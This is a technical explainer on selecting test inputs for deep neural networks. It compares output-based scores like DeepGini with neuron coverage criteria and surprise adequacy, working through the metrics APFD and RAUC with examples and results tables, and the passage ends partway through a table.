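# Selecting Test Inputs for Deep Neural Networks by Neuron Activation and Neuron Sensitivity

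## Choosing what to test when labels are expensive

Test input selection for deep neural networks means choosing which unlabelled inputs people should label first. A deep neural network is a program that learns its rules from labelled examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers, which take an image or a text and output a class, such as "cat" or "sports news". To test a classifier, a team runs it on an input and compares the predicted class with the correct one. Running the network takes little effort, but a person usually has to provide the correct class.

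Labelling can be very slow. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2019). Some inputs also need an expert to label them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a file without executing it in a sandbox.

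Suppose a team has 100,000 unlabelled images and money to label 1,000. If the network is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 faults (inputs that the network misclassifies), and the other 950 labels will only confirm correct answers. A useful method selects 1,000 images that include more faults, without using any labels.

Hu, Guo and colleagues surveyed 90 papers in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*. They formally define the task as choosing, from an unlabelled test set, the subset on which a given network performs worst, where the subset's size must equal the labelling budget. They found 14 names for this task in 46 papers, including "test selection", "misclassification detection" and "failure prediction". They distinguish it from estimating a network's accuracy, which needs a representative sample. Inputs chosen to expose faults are deliberately unrepresentative,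 so the network's accuracy on them does not indicate its accuracy in use.

### Neurons and activations

A network computes in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron outputs a single number for a given input, its activation. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write the calculation as a weighted sum passed through a fixed function:

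activation = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of the previous layer, the weights w and the constant b are learned in training, and σ is the activation function. σ is often ReLU, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With weights 0.5 and −1, constant 0.1 and incoming activations 2 and 0.6, the sum is 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second incoming activation rises to 2, the sum drops to −0.9 and the neuron outputs 0.

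The last layer has one neuron per class, and a function called softmax turns the values of these neurons into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer before the last is called the penultimate layer.

What counts as one neuron depends on the type of layer. In a fully connected layer, where every unit takes in all the activations of the previous layer, each unit is one neuron. A convolutional layer, the standard layer for processing images, slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image and computes a number at every position. These numbers form a feature map. *HarDNN* (2020), a study of which parts of such networks are most vulnerable, counts every position as a neuron, and *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likewise describes a feature map as a set of neurons. Work on coverage testing commonly pools the positions into one number and treats the whole map as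 one neuron.

The choice greatly changes the count. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues list 258 neurons and Pei and colleagues 268. Counting each feature map once gives 258, with 6 + 6 + 16 + 16 in the convolutional and pooling layers and 120 + 84 + 10 in the fully connected ones. The ten extra may come from counting the ten outputs twice, before and after softmax. Counting every position in each feature map gives 5,814. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, list 44,426, which is exactly the number of weights and constants in a LeNet-5 for 28-by-28 images, so it is almost certainly a count of parameters, not neurons. Several methods use "the top 10% of neurons" or "the share of neurons activated", and such percentages are comparable only between papers that use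 the same counting method.

The question of what counts as a neuron arises again with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module with two fully connected layers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) count as neurons the outputs of the attention module, both before and after its final projection, and the intermediate and final outputs of the feed-forward module. They leave out the queries, keys and values, the vectors the attention module uses to mix information between tokens, because they regard these as intermediate steps. In the base version of BERT, a widely used 12-layer language model, this definition gives 5,376 neurons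 per block and 64,512 in all.

A transformer neuron still produces one number per token, but a test needs one number per input. Ren and colleagues average over the tokens, much as one would pool over the positions of a feature map. Averaging makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a strong response to a single token. A neuron that outputs 12.8 on one token and 0 on the other 127 gets an activation of 0.1, so it would not count as activated at a threshold of 0.5.

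### Ranking the pool and scoring the ranking

Selection picks a subset of the pool that fits the budget, while prioritisation ranks the whole pool so that labellers can start at the top and stop when the money runs out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, point out that any ranking yields a selection, since one can take the top of the list. The reverse does not hold, because some selection methods choose a set without ranking the rest of the pool. However, a method that considers the set as a whole can avoid choosing many inputs that reveal the same weakness, such as a hundred blurred sevens that the network reads as ones, which are a hundred faults but may share a single underlying weakness.

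Four measures recur in the experiments, and all of them weight every fault equally. To see how they differ, suppose a pool of ten inputs contains three faults, a method ranks those faults 1st, 3rd and 6th, and the budget allows four labels.

**Fault detection rate (FDR)** is the share of the selected inputs that are faults. Two of the top four inputs are faults, so the FDR is 2/4 = 0.50.

**Test-relative coverage** divides the number of faults found by the budget or by the number of faults in the pool, whichever is smaller. Here that is 2/3 = 0.67. FDR cannot reach 1 when the budget exceeds the number of faults, as it does here with four labels and three faults, but test-relative coverage can. Hu and colleagues warn of the opposite problem with a widely used "fault detection ratio" when faults outnumber the budget. If such a ratio divides by all the faults in the pool, a perfect selection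 of 100 inputs from a pool with 1,000 faults scores only 10%.

**Average percentage of fault detection (APFD)** judges the whole ranking and needs no budget. With N inputs, M faults and S the sum of the places at which the faults appear,

APFD = 1 − S/(N·M) + 1/(2N)

In the example S = 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, so APFD = 1 − 10/30 + 1/20 = 0.72.

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the **ratio of areas under the fault curve (RAUC)** as its main measure. To compute it, count the faults found so far after each label, add up these counts, and divide by the total for a perfect ranking. In the example, with N = 10 labels and M = 3 faults, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which add up to 23. A perfect ranking would give 1, 2, 3 and then 3 for every remaining label, adding up to N·M − M(M − 1)/2 = 27. The RAUC is therefore 23/27,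 or about 0.85.

| Measure | This ranking | Perfect ranking | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR, four labels | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Test-relative coverage, four labels | 0.67 | 1 | 0.40 |
| APFD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| RAUC | 0.85 | 1 | 0.61 |

The APFD of a perfect ranking is below 1, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. A perfect ranking puts the M faults in places 1 to M, so S = M(M + 1)/2. Substituting,

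APFD = 1 − (M + 1)/(2N) + 1/(2N) = 1 − M/(2N) = 1 − p/2

where p = M/N is the share of the pool that are faults. The same algebra gives p/2 for the worst ranking, with all the faults at the end. Random order averages 0.50 whatever p is.

Raw APFD figures are hard to compare between pools because the ceiling depends on the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues tested an image network that classified 80.3% of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) correctly, so the ceiling there is about 0.90. Their BERT model classified 99.0% of DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) correctly, so the ceiling is 0.995. The DeepGini scoring method reached 0.772 on the photographs and 0.907 on the texts. Rescaled so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the perfect one gets 1, these scores become 0.84 and 0.91, which removes nearly half of the gap. Feng and colleagues rescale their APFD figures in this way, so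 their 0.984 for LeNet-5 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, isn't comparable with unscaled figures.

A perfect order always has an RAUC of 1, but the score for random order depends on the pool's error rate, p. For a large pool, it is about 1/(2 − p). Liu and colleagues' results are close to this formula. One of their networks was wrong on 45% of TinyImageNet, a 200-class photograph set, where the formula gives 0.646 and they measured 0.650. On pools of adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors, random order averaged 0.834, so an RAUC of 0.89 on such a pool is only a modest improvement.

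Liu and colleagues also report RAUC for the first 500 inputs alone, which is more relevant to a team with a small labeling budget. The two scores can differ widely. On MNIST with LeNet-5, DeepGini scores 0.985 over the whole pool and 0.720 over the first 500.

### The cheap rival: DeepGini

DeepGini is an output-based score: it uses only the final class probabilities. For an input to which the network gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … over the classes, the score is

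DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

An output of (0.5, 0.5) scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, while an output of (0.9, 0.1) scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The inputs with the highest scores go to the labellers first.

Feng and colleagues borrowed the formula from Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a set is. If 90% of the tickets in a bag name one class and 10% name another, two tickets drawn with replacement have a 0.18 chance of differing. When the network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, two draws often differ, and Feng and colleagues argue that the network is then more likely to be wrong. The score is highest when all classes are equally probable, reaching 0.50 for two classes and 0.90 for ten. In their three-class example, outputs of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) score 0.64, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.34, and the team labels the highest-scoring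 inputs first.

The choice of formula makes little difference. Inputs can also be ranked by the highest probability alone, by the margin between the top two, or by entropy, another measure of spread. With two classes, all of these give the same order as DeepGini. With more classes the orders can differ, but seldom by much. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues measured APFD between 0.771 and 0.778 for all four.

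DeepGini is a serious baseline because it is simple to run and needs no training data or access to the hidden layers. The team runs the network once on each input, computes a score with one line of arithmetic and sorts the inputs by score. A method that reads internal activations has to find more faults than DeepGini, or different ones, to justify the extra work.

### Why look inside the network

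The argument for doing so is that output-based scores can miss confident errors. When a network gives a high probability to the wrong class, DeepGini ranks that input near the bottom of its list.

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the class scores. A gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88 and the input a DeepGini score of 0.21; a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and 0.013. The gap generally widens as an input moves away from the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, even if the training data contained nothing similar. In a toy problem from Li and colleagues with two crescent-shaped classes, a score based on closeness to the boundary marks regions far from it as safe, including regions with no training data.

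*TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls such faults "remote bugs" and reports that most misclassified CIFAR-10 images in its test had high confidence. This finding needs some caution because the paper's formula for confidence is the DeepGini score, which rises with doubt, while its text describes the score as falling with doubt. It is therefore unclear which end of the histogram represents high confidence.

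The 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues give firmer evidence. DeepGini's APFD on CIFAR-10 was 77.2% on unaltered images, 70.1% on images with blur, noise and similar damage, and 49.6% on a pool that was half adversarial. Part of the decline may occur because the highest possible APFD falls as faults become more common. But 49.6% is about what a random order would score, whatever the share of faults. A likely reason for the low score is that some attacks keep pushing an image after it has crossed the decision boundary, so it ends up deep in the wrong class. The same collapse occurred on two other small image sets, but on the three transformer models DeepGini still reached between 75.8% and 84.3% on adversarial pools.

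Output-based scores also waste labels on inputs that the network classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues note that the gap between the top class and the others is often small even when the network is right, so many correct inputs rank near the top of the list. They compare the class probabilities from up to 30 versions of the network saved at different stages of training, and rank first the inputs whose probabilities vary most. This method does not use hidden layers, and on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network it raised the RAUC to 0.952, from 0.942 with DeepGini. Using hidden layers is therefore one of several ways to address confident errors, although it does not require saved versions from training.

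Hidden layers may help in choosing test inputs because the class probabilities are a function of the penultimate layer's activations, so those activations hold at least as much information as the output, and usually more. LeNet-5, for example, reduces 84 penultimate activations to ten probabilities, and two inputs can produce the same probabilities from quite different activations. Only experiments can show whether a particular score extracts the extra information. Huang and colleagues add that developers who want to repair a network need to know which neurons were involved in an error.

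Methods that read the hidden layers use three signals:

- **Activated neurons.** Coverage criteria, which Pei and colleagues introduced, call a neuron activated when its output exceeds a threshold, and favour inputs that activate many neurons or ones that earlier tests left inactive.
- **Distance from training activations.** Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data.
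- **Movement under a small change.** NSS, the method of Huang and colleagues, alters each input slightly, for instance by rotating or blurring it, and adds up how far the activations of the most sensitive neurons move.

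## Selecting inputs by which neurons they activate

Coverage criteria come from ordinary software testing, where programmers record which parts of the code their tests run. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of instructions that at least one test executes. A test cannot reveal a mistake in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a warning sign. Space engineering standards require 100% statement coverage for the two most critical levels of software, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepGauge*.

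Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because every input runs through practically the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each of 15 networks. But inputs differ in which neurons they activate, so Pei and colleagues proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines. In their example, a network tells cars from faces and has neurons that respond to noses and to the colour red. Few photographs contain a red nose, so ordinary testing could miss that the network mistakes a clown for a car.

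### Neuron activation coverage

The neuron activation coverage (NAC) of a set of inputs, at a threshold t, is

NAC = (number of neurons with an activation above t for at least one input in the set) / (number of all neurons)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has a "for all inputs" sign, which literally requires every input to activate the neuron. The surrounding text describes the version above, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) use that version in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

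Pei and colleagues often used a threshold of 0.75. Where layers had different ranges, they first rescaled each layer's activations, separately for each input, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Ten random inputs then covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. All 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three versions of LeNet.

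They also checked whether the activated neurons reflect what an image shows. Each digit activated about 84 of the 268 neurons they counted in LeNet-5. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. A set of inputs that activates many different neurons is therefore likely to be varied, but it won't necessarily reveal many faults.

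DeepXplore alters existing inputs until similar networks disagree about them, rather than selecting inputs from a pool, and can also try to raise coverage. In three runs on MNIST, adding the coverage goal raised NAC by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade because the resulting images were more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the pixel distance between each new image and its original, so the result shows that the images were changed more, but not that they exposed more kinds of fault.

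### The DeepGauge criteria

Ma and colleagues found that NAC was almost the same for ordinary test images as for sets with adversarial images added. They attribute this to using a single threshold for all neurons, although one neuron's output may vary slightly around a high value and another's widely around a low one. Rescaling each input separately is another problem, because a value of 0.3 can mean a strong response in one image and a weak one in another.

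Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl show in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that coverage also depends on the activation function. The sigmoid function always gives a positive output, so at a threshold of 0 a single input covers nearly every neuron in a sigmoid network. The same input would cover far fewer neurons in a tanh network, because tanh gives values between −1 and 1. So two equally accurate networks can get very different coverage from the same tests.

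Ma and colleagues replace the threshold shared by all neurons with a range for each neuron, from its lowest to its highest activation on the training data, for example 0 to 2.

- **k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC)** divides every neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that at least one input reaches. With k = 4, an activation of 1.3 covers the third section, from 1.0 to 1.5. Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 or 10,000.
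- **Neuron boundary coverage (NBC)** concerns activations outside the range. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below its training minimum and one above its maximum, and NBC is the share of these regions that at least one input reaches. An activation of 2.4 covers the upper one.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC)** uses only the upper regions. It is the share of neurons that at least one input pushes above their training maximum.
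- **Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC)** compares neurons within a layer. It is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer. In a large network, this is nearly the same as counting inputs, because almost every input produces a different pattern. With ResNet-50, 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns even at k = 1.

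*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes several even stricter criteria. One requires tests to show that a change in one neuron's sign affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

### Two ways to turn coverage into a ranking

Coverage describes a set of inputs, so ranking individual inputs requires another rule. Feng and colleagues took two such rules from ordinary software testing. The coverage-total method (CTM) ranks inputs by how much each one covers on its own. The coverage-additional method (CAM) builds the ranking one input at a time, always adding the input that covers the most neurons not yet covered. Once no remaining input covers a new neuron, CAM ranks the rest by CTM.

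Suppose four inputs produce these activations in five neurons, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

CTM gives the order A, B, C, D. CAM also starts with A, which covers n₁ to n₄. B and C would add no new neurons, but D adds n₅, so CAM picks D second. Coverage is then 5/5, so CAM orders the remaining inputs by their totals, which gives A, D, B, C. If C is the only input that reveals a fault, testers reach it third with CTM and last with CAM.

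With a threshold of 0.75 instead, A covers n₁ and n₃, B covers n₁, C covers n₃, and D covers nothing. Coverage now reaches its maximum of 2/5 with A alone, and D ranks last again.

CTM cannot rank inputs at all with some criteria. If the five neurons form one layer, each input covers exactly one neuron under top-1 coverage (n₁ for A and B, n₃ for C, n₅ for D), so all four tie. KMNC has nearly the same problem, because an input covers one section of every neuron whose output stays within its training range. CAM can still use KMNC, and because each neuron has k sections, it can select many more inputs before none of the remaining ones adds coverage.

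Feng and colleagues measured how soon this happens on the 10,000 MNIST test images with LeNet-5. The table gives their rescaled APFD figures.

| Criterion | Highest coverage | Inputs needed to reach it | APFD, CTM | APFD, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC, threshold 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| NAC, threshold 0.75 | 84% | 22 | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| NBC | 8% | 38 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| SNAC | 14% | 35 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
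| TKNC, k = 1 | 66% | 86 | none | 0.023 |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 63% | 8,814 | none | 0.599 |

DeepGini scored 0.984 on the same images. With every coverage criterion except KMNC, CAM chose fewer than 100 of the 10,000 inputs for the coverage they added, so it scored almost the same as CTM wherever both methods apply.

Several of these numbers probably reflect how the program handled ties. A stricter version of NBC widens each neuron's range by one standard deviation. The images crossed only two of its 516 boundaries, so almost all of them must have tied at zero, but it also scored 0.638. Random tie-breaking would give about 0.5, so the program may have kept tied images in their original file order. The 0.023 for top-1 coverage is even less likely to reflect the criterion itself, because the 9,914 images left after saturation all tie. The score would be this low if the calculation treated every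 fault outside the first 86 images as found last.

### Whether higher coverage means more faults

The first evidence for the finer criteria came from adversarial images. Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of a test set, added an equal number of adversarial images and measured again. With LeNet-4 and one of the attacks, KMNC rose from 39.7% to 52.3% and SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7%. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects.

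However, the second set was twice as large, and adding inputs of any kind tends to raise coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, tested this with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a 20-layer ResNet. The images had a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

Chen and colleagues then kept the test set size fixed at 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. For nine pairs of dataset and model, covering images, speech and steering, they built 500 sets for each setting, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They correlated each set's coverage with its share of faults and its share of adversarial inputs. The five neuron criteria (NAC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC) generally did not reach even a moderate positive correlation with either share, though SNAC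 did best.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether deliberately raising coverage produces better tests. They added a term to two standard attacks to favour even activation across a layer, which switches on neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. Each test suite started as 100 images spread equally over the classes. The researchers varied the term's strength, the layer it acted on and the attack settings to generate 2,095 suites for eight networks that read digits, classify CIFAR-10 images or steer a car.

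For each network, attack and threshold (0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.75), they correlated NAC with the share of altered images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. The two strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one digit-recognition network under one attack. At the same thresholds, the other attack on that network gave −0.16 and −0.10. A 56-layer ResNet had moderate positive correlations, mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, under both attacks. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural (44 of 64 results were negative), and it more often narrowed the range of predicted classes than widened it.

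The added term competes with the attack, so the design makes a negative result somewhat more likely. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the term to 35% with the term at its strongest, and part of that drop may have little to do with coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not call coverage useless. Their results are strong evidence against using coverage as a goal for generating tests. The study by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to choosing from a fixed pool, where nobody alters the inputs.

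Selecting images by coverage does not seem to yield better training data either. Yang and colleagues split generated images into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on each group. The two sets of networks did not differ significantly in quality.

Each neuron's range and the feature it detects both come from the training data. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a test set may therefore reach high coverage because it shares the training set's biases. For example, if the training photographs contain no snow, the network may have no neuron for snow, and a test set without snow can still reach full coverage.

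### Coverage rankings in the 2026 comparison

Li and colleagues ranked clean, corrupted and adversarial pools from six datasets, using NAC and KMNC with both CTM and CAM. The datasets include Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographed house numbers), ImageNet-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and AG News (news articles). Each cell gives the unscaled APFD in percent for the clean, corrupted and adversarial pools, in that order.

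| Dataset | NAC, CTM | NAC, CAM | KMNC, CTM | KMNC, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 31.9 / 52.2 / 63.5 | 49.9 / 49.9 / 49.9 | 50.7 / 45.5 / 26.7 | 41.0 / 46.7 / 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2 / 48.2 / 54.9 | 50.0 / 49.8 / 50.1 | 49.7 / 47.8 / 33.6 | 39.7 / 41.3 / 53.4 |
| SVHN | 67.0 / 69.4 / 69.4 | 50.9 / 50.3 / 50.0 | 49.7 / 45.7 / 27.5 | too slow |
| ImageNet-100 | 67.9 / 66.7 / 67.1 | 49.7 / 50.0 / 49.9 | 53.0 / 52.6 / 54.1 | too slow |
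| AG News | 52.3 / 42.7 / 42.7 | 49.7 / 49.3 / 50.3 | 49.5 / 47.9 / 47.2 | 76.9 / 67.4 / 62.5 |
| DBPedia | 28.1 / 28.8 / 25.4 | 50.8 / 50.1 / 50.0 | 59.7 / 39.7 / 44.3 | too slow |

A random order scores 50 on average, and only 11 of the 63 scores are above 55. NAC with CAM scores within one point of 50 in all 18 pools, which would be expected if coverage saturated after a few inputs and the program left the rest in arbitrary order. Falling back to CTM would have brought the score close to the CTM column, as it did for Feng and colleagues.

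NAC with CTM has the highest APFD on adversarial SVHN, at 69.4, and the second highest on adversarial Fashion-MNIST, at 63.5. It ranks first on SVHN largely because other methods score much lower on the adversarial pool than on the clean one. DeepGini, for example, drops from 88.7 to 50.3, while NAC with CTM rises slightly from 67.0.

Although the score is nearly constant, rescaling it reveals some improvement. Faults make up 4.6% of the clean pool, so its score of 67.0 rescales to 0.68. If faults made up 40% of the adversarial pool, its score of 69.4 would rescale to 0.82.

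Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes happen to activate rare internal states, which coverage then detects. This explanation does not quite fit NAC with CTM, which counts the neurons an input activates and gives rare neurons no extra weight. A simpler possibility is that the attacks add faint noise, which activates additional neurons. Even slight noise could have this effect in Fashion-MNIST, where clothes appear on a plain black background. Half of the adversarial pool consists of attacked images, so a count that separates attacked images from ordinary ones will score well even if it does not identify the ordinary images that the network misclassifies.

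The clean Fashion-MNIST pool supports this reading. NAC with CTM has an APFD of 31.9 there, so the faults tend to activate fewer neurons than the correctly classified images. Reversing that ranking would raise the APFD to 68.1, and the reversed rankings on DBPedia would score between 71 and 75. The number of activated neurons is evidently related to faults, but the direction depends on the network and the data, and a team without labels does not know whether to start with the inputs that activate the most neurons or the fewest. Labelling a small random sample first may not reveal the direction, since 100 images from the clean SVHN pool would include only about five faults.

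The KMNC results fit the idea of rare states better. An input covers one KMNC section for every neuron whose output is within its training range, so CTM ranks the inputs with the most neurons outside their ranges last. KMNC with CTM scored 26.7, 33.6 and 27.5 on the three adversarial pools of small images, so the inputs ranked last were mostly faults.

NBC counts exactly the neurons that KMNC misses, so NBC with CTM should rank inputs in the reverse order of KMNC with CTM, apart from ties. It should score about 73 on Fashion-MNIST, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 72 on SVHN. These scores would be higher than the best that Li and colleagues report for any method on these pools, which are 66.8, 56.4 and 69.4. They left out NBC, SNAC and TKNC because earlier studies had found little correlation between such criteria and faults.

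This is deduced from the definitions and would need to be confirmed by running the ranking. The same calculation gives about 50 on the clean versions of those three datasets, and between 46 and 56 on the adversarial pools of the three transformer models. Counting neurons outside their training range may therefore be useful against attacks on small convolutional networks, but there is little evidence so far that it finds ordinary faults.

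## Comparing an input's activations with the training data

Surprise adequacy uses the activation values themselves to measure how unusual an input's activations are as a whole. Boundary coverage only checks whether each neuron's output is outside its training range. If that range was 0 to 2, it treats a new output of 2.1 the same as one of 20. Checking neurons one by one also misses unusual combinations. If two neurons were always both high or both low on the training images, an input that makes one high and the other low is unusual, even though each value is within its range.

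Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced this comparison in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They run the network on every training input and record the activations of a chosen group of neurons, often a single layer, as that input's activation trace. They then compare each new input's trace with the stored ones. This gives one number per input, so a team can sort a pool of inputs by it. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) names this as the main difference from coverage criteria.

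For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare an input only with training inputs of its predicted class. If the network classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, the activations may be ordinary for the training set as a whole, which contains many dogs, but they are probably unusual for a cat.

### Likelihood-based surprise (LSA)

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve, the kernel K, on every training trace and averages the heights of these curves at the new trace. With a(x) for the trace of input x, and n training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

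density(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log density(x)

The minus sign makes rare activations score high. Suppose a single neuron has training activations of 1 and 2, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. A new activation of 1.5 then has a density of 0.48 and an LSA of 0.73, while an activation of 4 has a density of about 0.00013 and an LSA of 8.9.

With thousands of neurons, the calculation becomes numerically unstable, so Kim and colleagues use one layer and drop neurons whose activations barely vary. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) also add a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, the table of how the neurons vary together. In rare cases the calculation still fails, and their program returns a surprise of 0, which usually puts the input near the bottom of the list.

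The choice of layer can matter more than the formula. Kim and colleagues tested how well surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones, using a measure on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On MNIST, LSA scored over 99% against one attack when computed from the first layer, but only 38% from the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images tended to be less surprising than the ordinary test images.

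### Distance-based surprise (DSA)

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs no density estimate. It takes three steps:

1. Find the training input of the predicted class whose trace is closest to the new input's. This is the reference point, and its distance from the new input is dist_a.
2. Starting from the reference point, find the closest training input of any other class. The distance between these two is dist_b.
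3. Divide: DSA = dist_a / dist_b.

The division expresses dist_a relative to the local gap between the classes. For example, a distance of 2 is large if the nearest other class is 1 away, but small if it is 20 away.

In an example with two neurons, every trace is a point on a plane. The training data contain two cats, at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two dogs, at (6, 0) and (7, 3). The network predicts "cat" for three new inputs, P at (2, 2), Q at (4, 0) and R at (5, 4). The cat at (2, 0) is the closest cat to each of them, and the dog closest to that cat is at (6, 0), so dist_b is 4 for all three.

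| Input | dist_a | dist_b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Q (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| R (5, 4) | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

R ranks first, which is sensible because it is 2.2 from the nearest dog and 5 from the nearest cat. But P and Q tie, even though Q is exactly halfway between a cat and a dog and P is more than twice as far from the nearest dog as from the nearest cat. DSA measures dist_b from the reference point rather than from the input, so it ignores the direction from the reference point to the input.

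DSA works only for classifiers, since a network that predicts a steering angle has no classes to compare. Its performance also depends on the choice of layer. For one attack on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues raised its score from 71.7% using all neurons to 90.5% using only the deepest hidden layer.

Finding the nearest neighbours takes so many comparisons that it may be impractical, according to *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021). A sample of the training data may be enough. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), surprise values from 10% of the training data correlated very closely with those from all of it.

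### Mahalanobis surprise (MDSA) and the per-class variants

In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) needed a score that took less computation for a Hyundai network that labels every pixel of a road scene. At the public prices they quote, labelling one second of video by hand would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

Their Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA) replaces the individual training traces of a class c with a summary, the mean trace μ and the covariance matrix S:

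MDSA(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)]

If the neurons vary independently, MDSA divides each neuron's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation and combines the results as in an ordinary distance. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 1 within the class and another has 0.2. An input that is 1 above the mean on only the first neuron has an MDSA of 1, but if it is 1 above the mean on only the second, its MDSA is 5. At Hyundai, surprise predicted the network's performance well enough to cut labelling costs by up to half with negligible error in the evaluation.

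A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single cloud of points, but the traces of some classes form several clouds. For example, some people write a seven with a bar and others without, so the sevens might form two clouds with their mean in the empty space between them. An input near that mean would get a low MDSA even though it resembles no training image. Multimodal LSA (MLSA) allows for this by fitting a mixture of several bell-shaped clouds, while multimodal MDSA (MMDSA) groups the traces into clusters and computes MDSA within the appropriate cluster.

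Each of these scores also has a per-class version, marked "PC", which builds a separate model for each class and uses the one for the predicted class. Without per-class models, LSA can fail to flag a dog that the network misclassifies as a cat.

Weiss and Tonella sorted pools directly by these scores, with the most surprising inputs first, and averaged the results over 100 separately trained networks per dataset. IMDB consists of film reviews that a transformer classifies as positive or negative. Each cell gives the APFD in percent, first for the ordinary test set and then for the same set with corrupted inputs added.

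| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
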